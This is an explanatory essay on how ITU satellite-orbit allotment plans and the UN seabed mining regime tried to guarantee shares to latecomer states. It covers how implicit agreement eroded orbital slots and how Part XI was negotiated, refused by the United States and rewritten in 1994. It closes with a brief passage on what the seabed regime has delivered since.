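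Before it can launch, though, Uganda has to convert the allotment into an assignment, a right to transmit on particular frequencies from a particular place. It files its design with the Bureau two to eight years before it wants to start. The Bureau checks the design against technical limits, calculates whether it would interfere with other states' allotments or networks, and publishes the results. Affected states have four months to comment. Uganda has to reach agreement with them or change the design until it no longer affects them.

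Once it has done so, the Bureau enters the assignment on a list, which protects it from later filings. Uganda can then notify the assignment for the master register, at most three years before use. If no satellite is in place within eight years of the original filing, ITU cancels the assignment but restores the allotment. A state therefore keeps its place after a failed attempt, whereas a lapsed claim in the unplanned bands is lost.

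A satellite that also served Kenya and Rwanda would need their explicit agreement. Neighbouring states can file together for a regional satellite as an additional system and keep their national allotments in reserve, but they must then negotiate for a slot like any other operator.

### Who has used the plan

Ten of the roughly 175 states with an entry in Appendix 30B had converted an allotment by May 2023, based on a count of the tables in ITU's status report. They are Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. None is in Africa, South Asia or the Pacific, and most converted their allotment only in the higher band. Foggia and Mendas write that many countries have converted theirs, which seems to be an overstatement.

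Countries can also enter the bands that governments planned for latecomers without a conversion, by filing for additional systems. With these included, ITU's list for the higher band held 126 networks in 2023. Brazil, India, Laos, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam all had some. But the heaviest users were France, Russia and Luxembourg, which had never needed a guarantee. They had filed 55 of the 126, including those for Eutelsat and for Intersputnik, the organisation the Soviet bloc created as an alternative to Intelsat. Sub-Saharan Africa had two, both filed by Côte d'Ivoire for RASCOM, a satellite organisation owned by African states.

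In 2019 governments added a special procedure, Resolution 170, to widen access to these bands. By March 2025 nobody had applied to use it, according to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025).

### How silence wore the guarantees down

An unused allotment is protected only if the state that holds it objects when somebody threatens it. Until the 2023 conference changed the rules, a state that failed to object could lose most of its protection without deciding to give it up.

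Under the ITU's rule of implicit agreement, a state's silence about a new satellite network counts as consent. If Luxembourg, for example, filed for a network that would interfere with Uganda's reserved slot, the Bureau published the filing in a regular technical circular and named Uganda as affected. If Uganda said nothing for four months, Luxembourg could ask the Bureau to send a reminder. If another 30 days passed without an answer, Uganda was treated as having agreed. Under the broadcasting plan for Europe, Africa and Asia, four months without a comment was enough until 2015, even without a reminder. In the Americas, it remained enough after that.

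After that, ITU counted the new network's interference as part of the slot's official condition, which it calls the reference situation. The Bureau then tested the next applicant against the lowered figure. A ministry with no satellite and perhaps one radio engineer kept having to read every circular to defend a slot it wasn't using.

ITU measures the effect in decibels (dB), which express ratios on a logarithmic scale. Ten decibels mean a factor of 10, twenty a factor of 100 and thirty a factor of 1,000. In the broadcasting plan the measure is a protection margin. At zero a slot has exactly the protection the planners intended, and at −10 dB it suffers ten times as much interference as they allowed for. ITU's report gives the lowest and highest margin across each country for the signal down to viewers:

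| State | Margin in 2000 (dB) | Margin in May 2023 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 3.6 to 8.6 | −22.3 to −21.6 |
| Laos | −1.8 to 3.0 | −23.0 to −20.7 |
| Belgium | 1.7 to 5.8 | −19.4 to −16.8 |
| Kenya | 2.8 to 5.4 | −15.4 to −12.6 |
| Germany | −0.2 to 3.7 | −0.6 to 2.8 |
| Tonga | 9.6 to 13.3 | 11.6 to 24.3 |

Uganda's lowest margin fell by about 26 dB, so interference relative to the signal grew nearly 400-fold. By 2023, more than sixty national entries had at least one point below −10 dB. The ITU attributes the general decline to the increasing use of implicit agreement. Poverty doesn't explain all of the decline, since Belgium was affected too. Tonga's margin improved because other states cancelled networks nearby.

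These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the networks on ITU's list transmit as filed, which some may never have done. The calculated figure is still the one that matters to a government deciding whether to pay for a satellite, because the government has no way to get the other networks removed.

Appendix 30B allotments held up better. The criterion there is a wanted signal 21 dB above all the interference combined, or about 126 to 1. Most allotments still met it or came close, and ITU (2024) again described the majority as not much degraded. But Barbados's allotment stood at −3.7 dB in the lower band, so the interference would have been more than twice as strong as the signal, and Malawi's stood at −9.0 dB in the higher band. The 2023 tables attribute damage to implicit agreement for 23 states, ten of them African, plus an entry for the former Yugoslavia. Some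 of that damage was slight, as with Liberia's allotment at 20.5 dB.

### The repair of 2023

Governments had known about the broadcasting problem for years when they adopted Resolution 559 in 2019. It let states with badly degraded entries apply for new ones at a different orbital position. The Bureau identified 55 eligible states, and 45 applied. By April 2023, after more than two years of negotiation with the governments of other satellite operators, 41 had their new assignments on ITU's lists.

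The World Radiocommunication Conference in Dubai later that year added all 41 to the plans. Forty replaced degraded entries, and one gave South Sudan its first entry. Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Malta and Seychelles had not finished the procedure, and the Bureau is helping them try again at the 2027 conference.

Uganda's new slot has a margin of between −4.7 and 0.5 dB, which is much better than −22 but still worse than the position Uganda held in 2000. The slot has also moved from 17° east to 26.6° west, so a satellite there would be about 23 degrees above the horizon in Kampala instead of about 72. Hills and buildings would block it more often, and its signal would pass through more rain.

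The repair was possible partly because the 2015 conference had lifted some restrictions on where broadcasting satellites could go, opening positions that states could apply for. Such positions might not be available if the slots were degraded again, so the 2023 conference also changed the rule. In the broadcasting plan for Europe, Africa and Asia, and in Appendix 30B, a network that degrades a reserved slot beyond a set tolerance now needs the slot owner's explicit agreement, according to ITU's *Space Plans*. Owners of damaged allotments in Appendix 30B can also apply to have them restored, and two had succeeded by March 2025.

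This is a real correction, since it requires the party making a request to get an answer. It came 23 years after the 2000 replanning, and for most of that time the protection ITU described as a guarantee depended on replying to correspondence.

### Tonga's slots and the free filings

Tonga made more of the orbit than any other latecomer, and it did so without using the plans. Between 1988 and 1990 the kingdom of about 100,000 people filed for sixteen geostationary positions under the first-come, first-served rules, though it had no satellites and did not need that many positions. After Intelsat and several governments protested, it settled for six. It leased them to foreign operators through Tongasat, a private company in which the king's daughter held a large stake. When an Indonesian company moved a satellite into one of these positions in 1993, the two countries had to settle the dispute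 themselves because the ITU cannot force anyone to leave a position.

Tonga also had guaranteed entries, which the ITU tables show as intact and unconverted. Few operators would pay for a slot whose beam could serve only Tonga. Its separate filings were worth money because they could cover a large part of Asia and the Pacific.

Operators and governments saw this as speculation and tightened the rules. Since 1997 the ITU has required a government to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company and give the contract dates, or lose the filing. It also charges for filings received after November 1998, though each state may make one a year for free. The new rules made it harder to hoard positions, as intended, but they also closed the route by which a small state without a satellite industry had earned something from the orbit.

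Some of that trade may continue through the free filings. ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) records one councillor's remark in May that developing countries often use their free filings to help developed ones. The councillor wanted to limit the entitlement to purposes such as regional satellite projects, but others defended it as important to developing countries. A working group that had failed to agree on filing charges passed the matter to ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference.

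A single remark from an unnamed councillor is thin evidence, but ITU's lists contain some odd entries. Papua New Guinea had nine additional broadcasting networks in 2023, as many as Japan and the Netherlands, which is hard to explain by domestic demand. A state may still benefit from helping a foreign operator. Uruguay let Venezuela use a position at 78° west for a satellite launched in 2008, in return for a tenth of the satellite's capacity. A state that lends its name to a filing for nothing does much worse, and the lists don't show which kind of deal a state made.

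### Value moves to low orbits

Meanwhile, customers have started to leave the geostationary ring. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to a geostationary satellite and back, a delay that is annoying on a telephone call and worse for many internet applications. The trip takes much less time with SpaceX's Starlink and Eutelsat's OneWeb, whose satellites orbit between about 500 and 1,200 km up. Satellites at these heights move across the sky, so an operator needs hundreds or thousands of them, and no state can have a fixed place among them as it can in the geostationary ring, at 31.5° east for example.

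The ITU has no allotment plan for low orbits. Large constellations follow the ordinary filing and coordination rules, which give earlier filers priority over later ones. The rules also require low-orbit networks to limit their interference with geostationary ones. A reserved geostationary slot is therefore still fairly safe from interference by Starlink, but Starlink competes for the customers who would have paid for a satellite in that slot.

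The shift is clearest in commercial results. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that Starlink and OneWeb brought in 45% of the revenue of KVH, which sells internet connections to ships, up from 30% a year earlier. It also reported that Eutelsat's revenue from OneWeb rose 65% in the first quarter. Two companies' results don't measure the whole market, but governments' priorities suggest the same shift. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026), about 80% of the 2027 conference's agenda concerns satellites and other systems above the ground.

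Control over their own territory still gives latecomer states one source of influence that does not depend on the plans. An operator needs a licence from Uganda to sell service there legally. Governments can attach conditions to these licences, and some have refused them or taken years to grant them.

### What the guarantee achieved

The plans did quite well on membership. Developing countries already belonged to ITU, so the plans added no members, but they kept a bitter dispute inside the organisation and greatly weakened the Bogotá claim. Developing states gained a legal right they could point to when it failed, and conferences returned to repair it in 2000, 2007, 2019 and 2023. Industrial states kept the filing system in the bands they cared about, which Smith thought essential because nobody would invest heavily in satellites without stable rules.

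Some states have waited decades for their guaranteed allotment. Most of those without one joined ITU after 1988, when the plan was already full of other states' entries. Croatia, Georgia and Moldova, members since the early 1990s, got theirs only in 2023, along with six other countries. Eritrea, Estonia, Latvia, Saint Lucia, Tajikistan, Timor-Leste and Turkmenistan still had none in March 2025, and neither did Palestine. In 2023, ITU warned that the growing number of additional networks made it increasingly hard to find newcomers a position free of interference.

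States have made little use of their allotments. Most of those in Appendix 30B were in good order in 2023, but their owners still hadn't converted them, so erosion isn't the main reason. A satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a single small country seldom has enough traffic to pay for one, so a satellite that serves only national territory makes little commercial sense. The plan also assumes ground dishes 5.5 metres across in the lower band and 2.7 metres in the higher one. ITU concedes that these don't match the small terminals people now use and couldn't meet the demand for many newer services. Developed states had correctly warned in 1985 that a plan would freeze old technology.

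Their promise that progress would make room for everyone is harder to judge. Many developing countries did get better satellite service, usually by buying capacity on regional or commercial satellites, but they were still customers, which is what they had been trying to change.

Bangladesh did buy its own satellite. It wanted to sell capacity to other countries in the region as well as serve its own people, so in 2015 it agreed to pay Intersputnik about $28 million to use a position at 119.1° east instead of its allotment at 133° east. The satellite has been there since 2018. The allotment was in good condition in 2023, with calculated signal quality of 23 dB in the lower band and 25 dB in the higher one.

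## How the seabed mining bargain was struck, refused and rewritten

Developing states asked for more from the seabed than they had asked for in orbit, where they won positions at the ITU that they could use once they had satellites. On the seabed they wanted an international mining company to work on everyone's behalf, the equipment to run it, and a share of other miners' earnings. Governments wrote those terms into a treaty in 1982 and removed most of them in 1994, and nobody mined the deep seabed commercially in between.

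### Pardo's warning and the ban on claims

Malta had been a UN member for less than three years when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, opened the UN debate on the seabed on 1 November 1967. He feared that the few states able to reach the ocean floor would take it for themselves, for both weapons and mining. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he wanted governments to consider some form of international control "before events take an irreversible course". He also read out a complaint from a US congressman, who asked "why the rush?" and thought existing law was adequate.

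Pardo's urgency rested partly on very optimistic estimates. Citing a book by John Mero, he told delegates that the nodules on the Pacific floor held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, and enough cobalt for 200,000 years. Known reserves on land would last 100 years for nickel and 40 for cobalt. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth between $40 and $100. If that was right, mining would be profitable almost immediately.

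He also warned that unrestricted mining would cap prices and shrink markets for countries that exported the same metals from land. Some developing states therefore needed seabed production to stay small, even though developing states hoped to share a large income from it.

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared in *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) that, until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the deep seabed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, so nearly half of the states recorded did not support the moratorium. An Assembly resolution is a recommendation, and the states with mining technology did not accept that this one bound them.

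The Declaration of Principles, adopted a year later as *UNGA Resolution 2749 (XXV)* (1970), won much wider support, with 108 votes in favour, none against and 14 abstentions. It barred states from claiming any part of the deep seabed and placed all exploration and mining there under an international regime "to be established". Industrial states still believed that they could mine until the regime's rules were agreed, while developing states believed that they could not.

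### One application, two sites

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea began in 1973 and had to settle who would do the mining. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) describes the two opening positions. Industrial states wanted an international body to license companies on a first-come, first-served basis, tax them and distribute the revenue. Developing states wanted the body to do the mining itself, with companies as partners at most. Money alone no longer satisfied them, because they hoped taking part directly would build skills useful in other industries. The industrial states would not accept a monopoly for the international body.

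The compromise was the parallel system, which Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, promoted in 1976. A company that wanted to mine would survey an area large enough for two mines and give the data to the International Seabed Authority. The Authority would choose one half as a reserved area for developing states or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. The company that did the survey would get a contract for the other half.

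The applicant doesn't know which half of the area it will lose, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly. It also pays for prospecting both halves, so the reserved sites cost latecomers nothing, and their number grows with every application. Unlike a satellite allotment, a reserved area belongs to no particular state, and no state has to review technical circulars to protect it.

But a reserved site is useless to an operator with no ship, equipment or money. Stoll points out that the parallel system made sense only if both sides could actually mine. Once the industrial states had accepted two sides, developing states could fairly ask how theirs would start mining. Most of the controversial clauses came from the attempt to answer that question.

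### What Part XI required

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers the seabed, and two annexes contain much of its detail. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of papers from the later renegotiation, governments would have lent the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guaranteed its borrowing for the other half. Each government's share followed the scale of contributions to the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter. If the first mine had cost $1 billion, the United States would have lent $125 million interest-free and guaranteed another $125 million. The Enterprise would also have paid the Authority nothing for its first ten years.

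Technology transfer was also compulsory. Every contractor had to promise to supply the Enterprise with the technology it used on the seabed, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions", if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on such terms in the open market. If somebody else owned the technology, the contractor had to obtain a written assurance from the owner or stop using it. Developing states could ask for the same help when they mined a reserved area that the contractor had surveyed. Stoll stresses how carefully the drafters closed the loopholes, but he also shows that the duty was limited. The recipient had to pay, and the promise would have expired ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

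To protect mines on land, Part XI capped seabed output for an interim 25 years. Each year the cap would rise by roughly 60% of the growth in world nickel consumption, as projected from the previous 15 years. Part XI reserved the first 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, about what planners expected one mine to yield, and the Authority would choose among the other applicants if there were too many. Developing countries that still lost export income could ask for compensation.

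A contractor also had to pay $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year from the day it got its contract, years before it sold any metal. Once production began, it could pay either 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% afterwards, or a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds that ran from 35% to 70%. The Authority would use the income to cover its own costs and divide the surplus among states, with special regard for developing countries and for peoples not yet independent.

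Each state had one vote in the Authority's Assembly, which decided questions of substance by a two-thirds majority. A Council of 36 members ran daily business, deciding the most sensitive matters by consensus and the rest by majorities of two thirds or three quarters. A review conference would reconsider the whole system fifteen years after commercial production began. If it failed to reach consensus within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments. Once three quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every party, including any that had voted against them.

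### The American refusal

Three US presidents had negotiated on this basis. In March 1981 Ronald Reagan's new administration announced a review of the draft, and in January 1982 he returned to the talks with six objectives. They included access to the seabed for all qualified miners, a decision-making role that reflected a state's interests and financial contribution, no amendments without American consent, and no compulsory transfer of private technology. In his *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference* (1982), Reagan promised to support ratification if the talks met these objectives.

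On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982) lists Israel, Turkey and Venezuela as the states that joined the United States in voting against it. Most of Western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. On 9 July Reagan announced that he would not sign, noting that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982).

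In the same statement Reagan conceded that world demand did not yet justify mining the seabed and that nobody knew when it would. Part of his reason for refusing a treaty on an industry that did not yet exist was the precedent it might set. One of his six objectives was that the treaty should not set "other undesirable precedents for international organizations", and developing states did hope it would set a precedent. They were also pressing for a UN code of conduct on technology transfer and for changes to patent law, and Stoll notes that some regarded the seabed clauses as a model for both.

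Better seabed terms might not have persuaded Reagan to join. Senator Richard Lugar, who favoured joining, argued at a later hearing that Reagan had demanded no changes outside the seabed provisions. To rebut that claim, the Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, where he recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The foundation campaigned against the convention, but the diary entry is Reagan's own and hard to dismiss. The developing states, which saw a public list of objections and a public promise, could not have known about the entry.

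The United States also lost little by staying out. In 1983 Reagan declared that it would follow most of the convention, including its navigation rules, and claim a 200-nautical-mile economic zone. Other governments accepted the American zone. The United States therefore enjoyed much of what the treaty offered without contributing to the Enterprise, which gave it a strong outside option.

### Mining rules outside the treaty

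Congress had prepared an alternative before Reagan took office. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 let the US government license American companies to explore the seabed, but barred commercial production before 1988. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the sites and presented the law as a stopgap until a satisfactory treaty came into force. It also set a light tax on future output to build a fund for sharing with other countries. In 1984 the government licensed four consortia.

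West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union passed laws of their own. In 1984 eight Western states, including the United States, agreed not to license overlapping sites. These measures gave investors something close to the licensing system that the industrial states had first proposed, without an Enterprise or a reserved half.

Some of the same governments also took part in the treaty system. After 1982 a Preparatory Commission worked on the Authority's rules and registered "pioneer investors", which had already spent heavily on exploration. France, Japan, India, China, the Soviet Union and a group of mostly Eastern European states registered. The Commission soon had to soften Part XI for them, agreeing to waive the $1 million annual fee for a period if the pioneers explored part of a reserved area free of charge and trained staff for the Enterprise.

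Ratifications came in slowly, and almost entirely from states with no mining industry to regulate. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 by July 1994 and described all but Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia as developing countries. The convention needed only 60 to enter into force, so it could become law for the states the Enterprise was meant to serve with almost none of the states expected to finance it.

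### The consultations of 1990 to 1994

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, invited about thirty interested states to an informal meeting in July 1990. He told them that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, that economic thinking had changed, and that the future of the convention "cannot be left to chance". The United States attended despite some initial scepticism.

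Britain named seven difficulties at the first meeting, and by the second there were nine: the cost to governments, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference, technology transfer, production limits, the compensation fund, the financial terms of contracts and the environment. Many were points the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. Delegates later dropped the environment from the list because they no longer disagreed about it.

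Fifteen meetings followed over four years. During the first two years the group found fairly detailed solutions to five of the nine issues. For production limits, compensation and financial terms, it thought it unwise to write detailed rules for an industry that might be decades away, and settled for general principles. From 1992 all states could attend, and between 75 and 90 delegations did.

No official records were kept of the talks, so that delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments to them. In August 1993 officials from eleven countries circulated an unsigned draft that became known as the "boat paper". The countries included the United States, Britain and Germany as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria, so the draft was hard to dismiss as a demand from the North. Sierra Leone submitted a rival text, but delegates worked mainly from the boat paper,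 which became the basis of the final agreement.

On 16 November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant that the original Part XI would come into force in November 1994. The member states would have to pay for an Authority and a new international tribunal without the richest contributors. The industrial states would be outside a functioning Authority, unable to influence its early decisions. Neither side wanted this, and delegates resolved the hardest points, which were voting in the Council and the event that would start the Enterprise's operations, mostly at a session in April 1994.

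The General Assembly adopted the result on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Russia abstained because it thought the new terms for early investors favoured American companies. American consortia licensed under the 1980 law now qualified if their government certified that they had spent at least $30 million, a tenth of it on the site they were applying for.

### How governments changed a treaty without amending it

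Under normal treaty law, an amendment might have required states that had ratified in good faith to ratify again. The negotiators instead wrote a second treaty, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which is presented as a means of implementing the first. Parties must read the two together, and the new text prevails where they conflict. Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, describes the effect more plainly as a substantial amendment of the seabed regime.

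Like the ITU rule, the Agreement treated silence as consent. A state that voted for it in New York would apply it provisionally from November 1994 unless it gave written notice otherwise. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign under a simplified procedure and would be bound twelve months after the Agreement's adoption unless it objected. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards automatically accepted the new terms. This was fairer than the ITU rule because governments first had to vote or sign, so none could lose a right merely by missing a circular.

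Developing states secured one safeguard in return. The Agreement could enter into force only after 40 states had consented, including at least seven that had invested in seabed exploration, five of them developed. If these investors had not joined by 16 November 1998, provisional application would have ended. The European Commission explained this as an assurance to developing states that their concessions would produce the intended ratifications. The safeguard worked, and the Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996. It would be worth copying in an AI agreement that trades weaker sharing terms for the participation of frontier states.

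### The two texts compared

| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the seabed | Common heritage of mankind, closed to national claims | The same, reaffirmed in the preamble | Kept |
| Reserved areas | One of every two sites | The same, but the company that surveyed the site has first refusal on a joint venture there | Kept, with conditions |
| The Enterprise | Mines on its own account with loans and guarantees from governments | The Authority's secretariat carries out its functions; initial mining only through joint ventures; no duty on governments to pay | Funding deleted, start postponed |
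| Technology | Contractors must supply it on commercial terms | Buyers go to the open market; the Authority may ask contractors and governments to cooperate | Compulsion deleted, cooperation kept |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; trade rules against subsidies apply | Deleted |
| Land-based producers | Compensation | Assistance from the Authority's surplus income | Softened |
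| Contract payments | Annual fee from the start; detailed rates | Annual fee only from commercial production; rates comparable to those for mining on land | Early fee deleted, rates postponed |
| Review conference | Could bind dissenters | Ordinary review at any time | Deleted |
| Council voting | Two-thirds or three-quarters majorities, or consensus | Groups of states can also block decisions | Rewritten |

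The Enterprise changed most. It no longer has any right to money from governments, and the Council will consider making it independent of the secretariat only after approving another operator's first mining plan or receiving a proposal for a joint venture. The European Commission told its member states that the Enterprise would not be "more than a kind of semi-autonomous body" for administering the Authority's minerals. The Commission doubted that the Enterprise could ever finance a mine from its profits, because developing countries would want to spend the profits on other things.

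The reserved areas survived, but the Enterprise's claim to them can lapse. If the Enterprise does not apply to work a site within fifteen years of becoming independent, or of the date the site was reserved, whichever is later, the company that surveyed the site may apply for it. That company must first offer in good faith to bring the Enterprise in as a partner. Because the fifteen years cannot run out before the Enterprise becomes independent, this is a long guarantee, and a better one than many satellite allotments had before 2023.

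Stoll finds some small gains for developing states on technology, among the losses. The duty to cooperate has no ten-year limit, and it now names developing states as beneficiaries alongside the Enterprise. But a request for cooperation is much weaker than a contract clause, and the phrase "fair and reasonable" still has no settled meaning. The European Commission thought it unlikely that anyone would use the remaining provisions.

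The loss of the production ceiling hurt fewer countries than one might expect. Under Part XI, the ceiling had protected every mine on land, including those in rich countries. The European Commission calculated that developing states produced 74% of the world's cobalt but only 45% of its copper, 28% of its manganese and 27% of its nickel. The ceiling gave even cobalt producers little protection, because a single seabed mine would have supplied more than a fifth of world consumption. Those producers were mostly poor countries, the largest being Zaire (now DR Congo). In exchange for the flawed ceiling, they got a fund financed only by contractors' payments and voluntary donations, so it has no money until someone mines or donates.

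The two sides never agreed on how heavy the original payments were. UN officials wrote in 1991 that the tax on profits compared favourably with what miners paid on land, while the European Commission maintained that seabed miners would pay more. Both may have been right, because the Commission was also counting the charges due before a mine made any profit. Oxman, an American law professor who had served on the US delegation, compares the old and new clauses with Reagan's complaints in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994) and concludes that the Agreement substantially accommodated those complaints.

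Under an old and little-noticed rule, an amendment to the seabed regime still binds every party once three quarters have ratified it, as the European Commission acknowledged. But the Council must now propose the amendment by consensus, so any state on the Council can block it. Oxman, assuming that the United States would join and take its seat, could therefore say that nobody would be able to amend the regime without American consent.

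### Who joined, and who did not

Germany acceded to the 1982 United Nations convention in October 1994, France, Japan and China ratified it in 1996, and Britain and Russia followed in 1997. The convention now has 172 parties, compared with 61 before its seabed terms were revised. The new terms can't explain the whole increase, because coastal states also wanted the economic zones and newly independent states joined many treaties at once. But the industrial states had held back for twelve years over Part XI, and most of them joined within three years of its revision.

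The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. Joining requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and the full Senate has never voted on joining. The Council still has a seat that the United States may claim as the state with the largest economy in November 1994. In June 2026 the International Seabed Authority (2026) told the parties that threats to start mining outside the convention were undermining its mandate.

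The concessions therefore brought in nearly every state they were aimed at except the United States, whose objections had shaped them most. The safeguard in the Agreement could not prevent this, since it required five developed investors but did not say which. Naming the United States would have let the Senate block the whole arrangement, so the drafters were probably right not to.

### Why the terms changed

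The fall in metal prices, the usual explanation for the rewriting of the bargain, accounts well for what governments postponed, but not for the earlier objections or the deletion of compulsory technology transfer. Private investment in seabed mining had practically stopped by 1990, so nobody needed a large secretariat, an active Enterprise or a full schedule of royalties. Low prices also made concessions easier for developing states, because the income they were giving up a share of no longer looked close. But Reagan had raised his objections while admitting that mining was not yet worthwhile, and governments could have postponed the technology transfer clause too, rather than deleting it.

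The turn to markets explains those deletions better. The objections stayed much the same between 1981 and 1990, but developing states became less willing to resist them. Stoll links this change to the failure of the proposed code of conduct on technology transfer and to the world trade negotiations, which were about to strengthen patents and other intellectual property rights. A seabed clause that forced companies to hand over technology would have been an isolated exception. The preamble of the 1994 Agreement refers to "market-oriented approaches".

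The end of the Cold War probably did less to bring about the 1994 rewrite than people suppose. It mainly improved the mood for negotiating, which Pérez de Cuéllar mentioned, and provided the example of the planned economies' collapse. The dispute had never been between East and West. The Eastern bloc abstained in 1982 along with most of Western Europe, and Moscow said it abstained in both 1982 and 1994 because the terms for early investors favoured the United States.

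Investors' strongest complaint was that they would be equipping a competitor. A contractor would survey a second site, pay the Authority and promise to sell its technology to an Enterprise with interest-free loans and a ten-year tax holiday. Oxman reports the American argument that private companies would have had little choice but to enter joint ventures with the Enterprise or with developing countries. The technology clause was milder than its reputation, since the Enterprise had to try the open market first and pay for what it bought. The terms were so unattractive because they combined this clause with subsidised finance and priority for the Enterprise under the production ceiling. Frontier AI developers could make the same complaint if a treaty required them to supply a publicly funded rival.

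Money and time pressure finally moved the developing states. The European Commission attributed their change of mind only to the political and economic changes of the preceding years and to the costs they would have had to bear without the industrialised world. The Commission was describing the other side's motives, so its account is not conclusive, but the sequence of events supports it. The consultations had gone on for more than three years when the sixtieth ratification arrived, and they finished within seven months of it.

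### The case for accepting and the charge of surrender

Developing states had good reasons to accept the revised terms. The original Part XI would have given the Enterprise a legal right to loans, but from governments that had not joined. It would also have let the Authority tax contractors, but the industrial states already had an alternative in national licences, and the contractors would have mined under those instead. By agreeing, developing states brought those miners under a single Authority, kept half the surveyed sites for common use, and made it much harder for any state to argue that the seabed was open to whoever got there first.

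They also had much to protect in the rest of the convention, which gave coastal states control over fish, oil and gas up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Pardo had told the Assembly in 1967 that offshore oil and gas were already known to be valuable. Wide acceptance of those zones was worth far more to Nigeria or Indonesia than a claim on future nodules. The exchange was much less attractive to a landlocked country such as Zambia, which gained no zone and, as a copper and cobalt exporter, also lost the production ceiling.

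Critics saw the outcome as a surrender by developing states. The Indian lawyer R. P. Anand called it the mutilation of an ideal. The European Commission's private assessment gives him some support, because it suggests that the industrial states had won on substance. The Commission reported that the "flaws and deficiencies" it had complained of were gone, and that some of the old language would remain "but without any undesirable consequences of a political, economic or operational nature".

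The charge is fair for the clauses on the Enterprise and technology, which were meant to make latecomers into miners instead of recipients. After 1994 those clauses depended on the goodwill of companies and on a market that did not exist. The charge is less fair for the reserved areas and the Authority's right to collect and distribute revenue, which are binding and do not depend on competitors' goodwill. The critics also have to say what the developing states should have done instead. Refusing would have preserved a better text, but the states able to carry it out had already declined to sign or ratify it.

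## What the seabed regime has delivered since 1994

The reserved areas and the Authority's right to collect and share revenue survived the 1994 rewrite, but by December 2026 no state had received any money from them because nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially. The Authority has approved contracts only for exploration, which let a contractor survey a site and test equipment but not sell metal. In July, 21 contractors held 31 of these contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Most are for nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. China sponsors five contracts, more than any other state. Public bodies in France, Germany, India, Russia and South Korea hold several of the others.

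Governments still fund the Authority, though the 1982 drafters expected mining to finance it. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that the Authority's proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind on their contributions, and six of those had never paid anything.

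Developing states have received some training, which contractors must provide. The International Seabed Authority's *MOF-ROK (CFC) 2027 At-Sea Training Programme* (2026), for example, lists five places at sea offered by South Korea's oceans ministry. In July the African Group asked for an assessment of what the training had done for the countries that sent trainees, which suggests that the Authority doesn't have one.

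### Who works the reserved areas

A company may apply for a reserved area if a developing state sponsors it and has effective control over it. Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Singapore, Jamaica and China have sponsored contractors in these areas. The Authority still holds the remaining reserved areas for the Enterprise or another sponsored company.

Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) first applied in 2008, when both belonged to Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company. They now belong to The Metals Company, which is also Canadian. NORI signed its contract in July 2011 and TOML followed in January 2012. Kiribati used a state-owned company, Marawa, which signed in 2015 and worked with The Metals Company until their agreement ended in late 2024. For several years, one foreign company had a stake in three reserved sites of about 75,000 square kilometres, each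 roughly the size of Panama.

Developing states had hoped to build skills this way, but in these three cases the company brought the money, ships and engineers, while the state provided its sponsorship and its eligibility for the site.

### What a sponsor receives and what it risks

NORI and TOML pay their sponsors an annual administration fee and have promised a further payment for any nodules they recover. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Tonga would get $2 a tonne, less than 0.5 per cent of the company's estimate of the material's value. No mine exists yet, but one producing 3 million tonnes a year, the size planners usually assume, would pay Tonga $6 million a year, or about $60 per resident. That would be useful income for a small government.

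Nauru, with about 12,000 people, worried that a claim for environmental damage could exceed anything it would earn. In 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask for a legal ruling on what a sponsor owes. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that hears seabed cases, gave its advisory opinion in February 2011.

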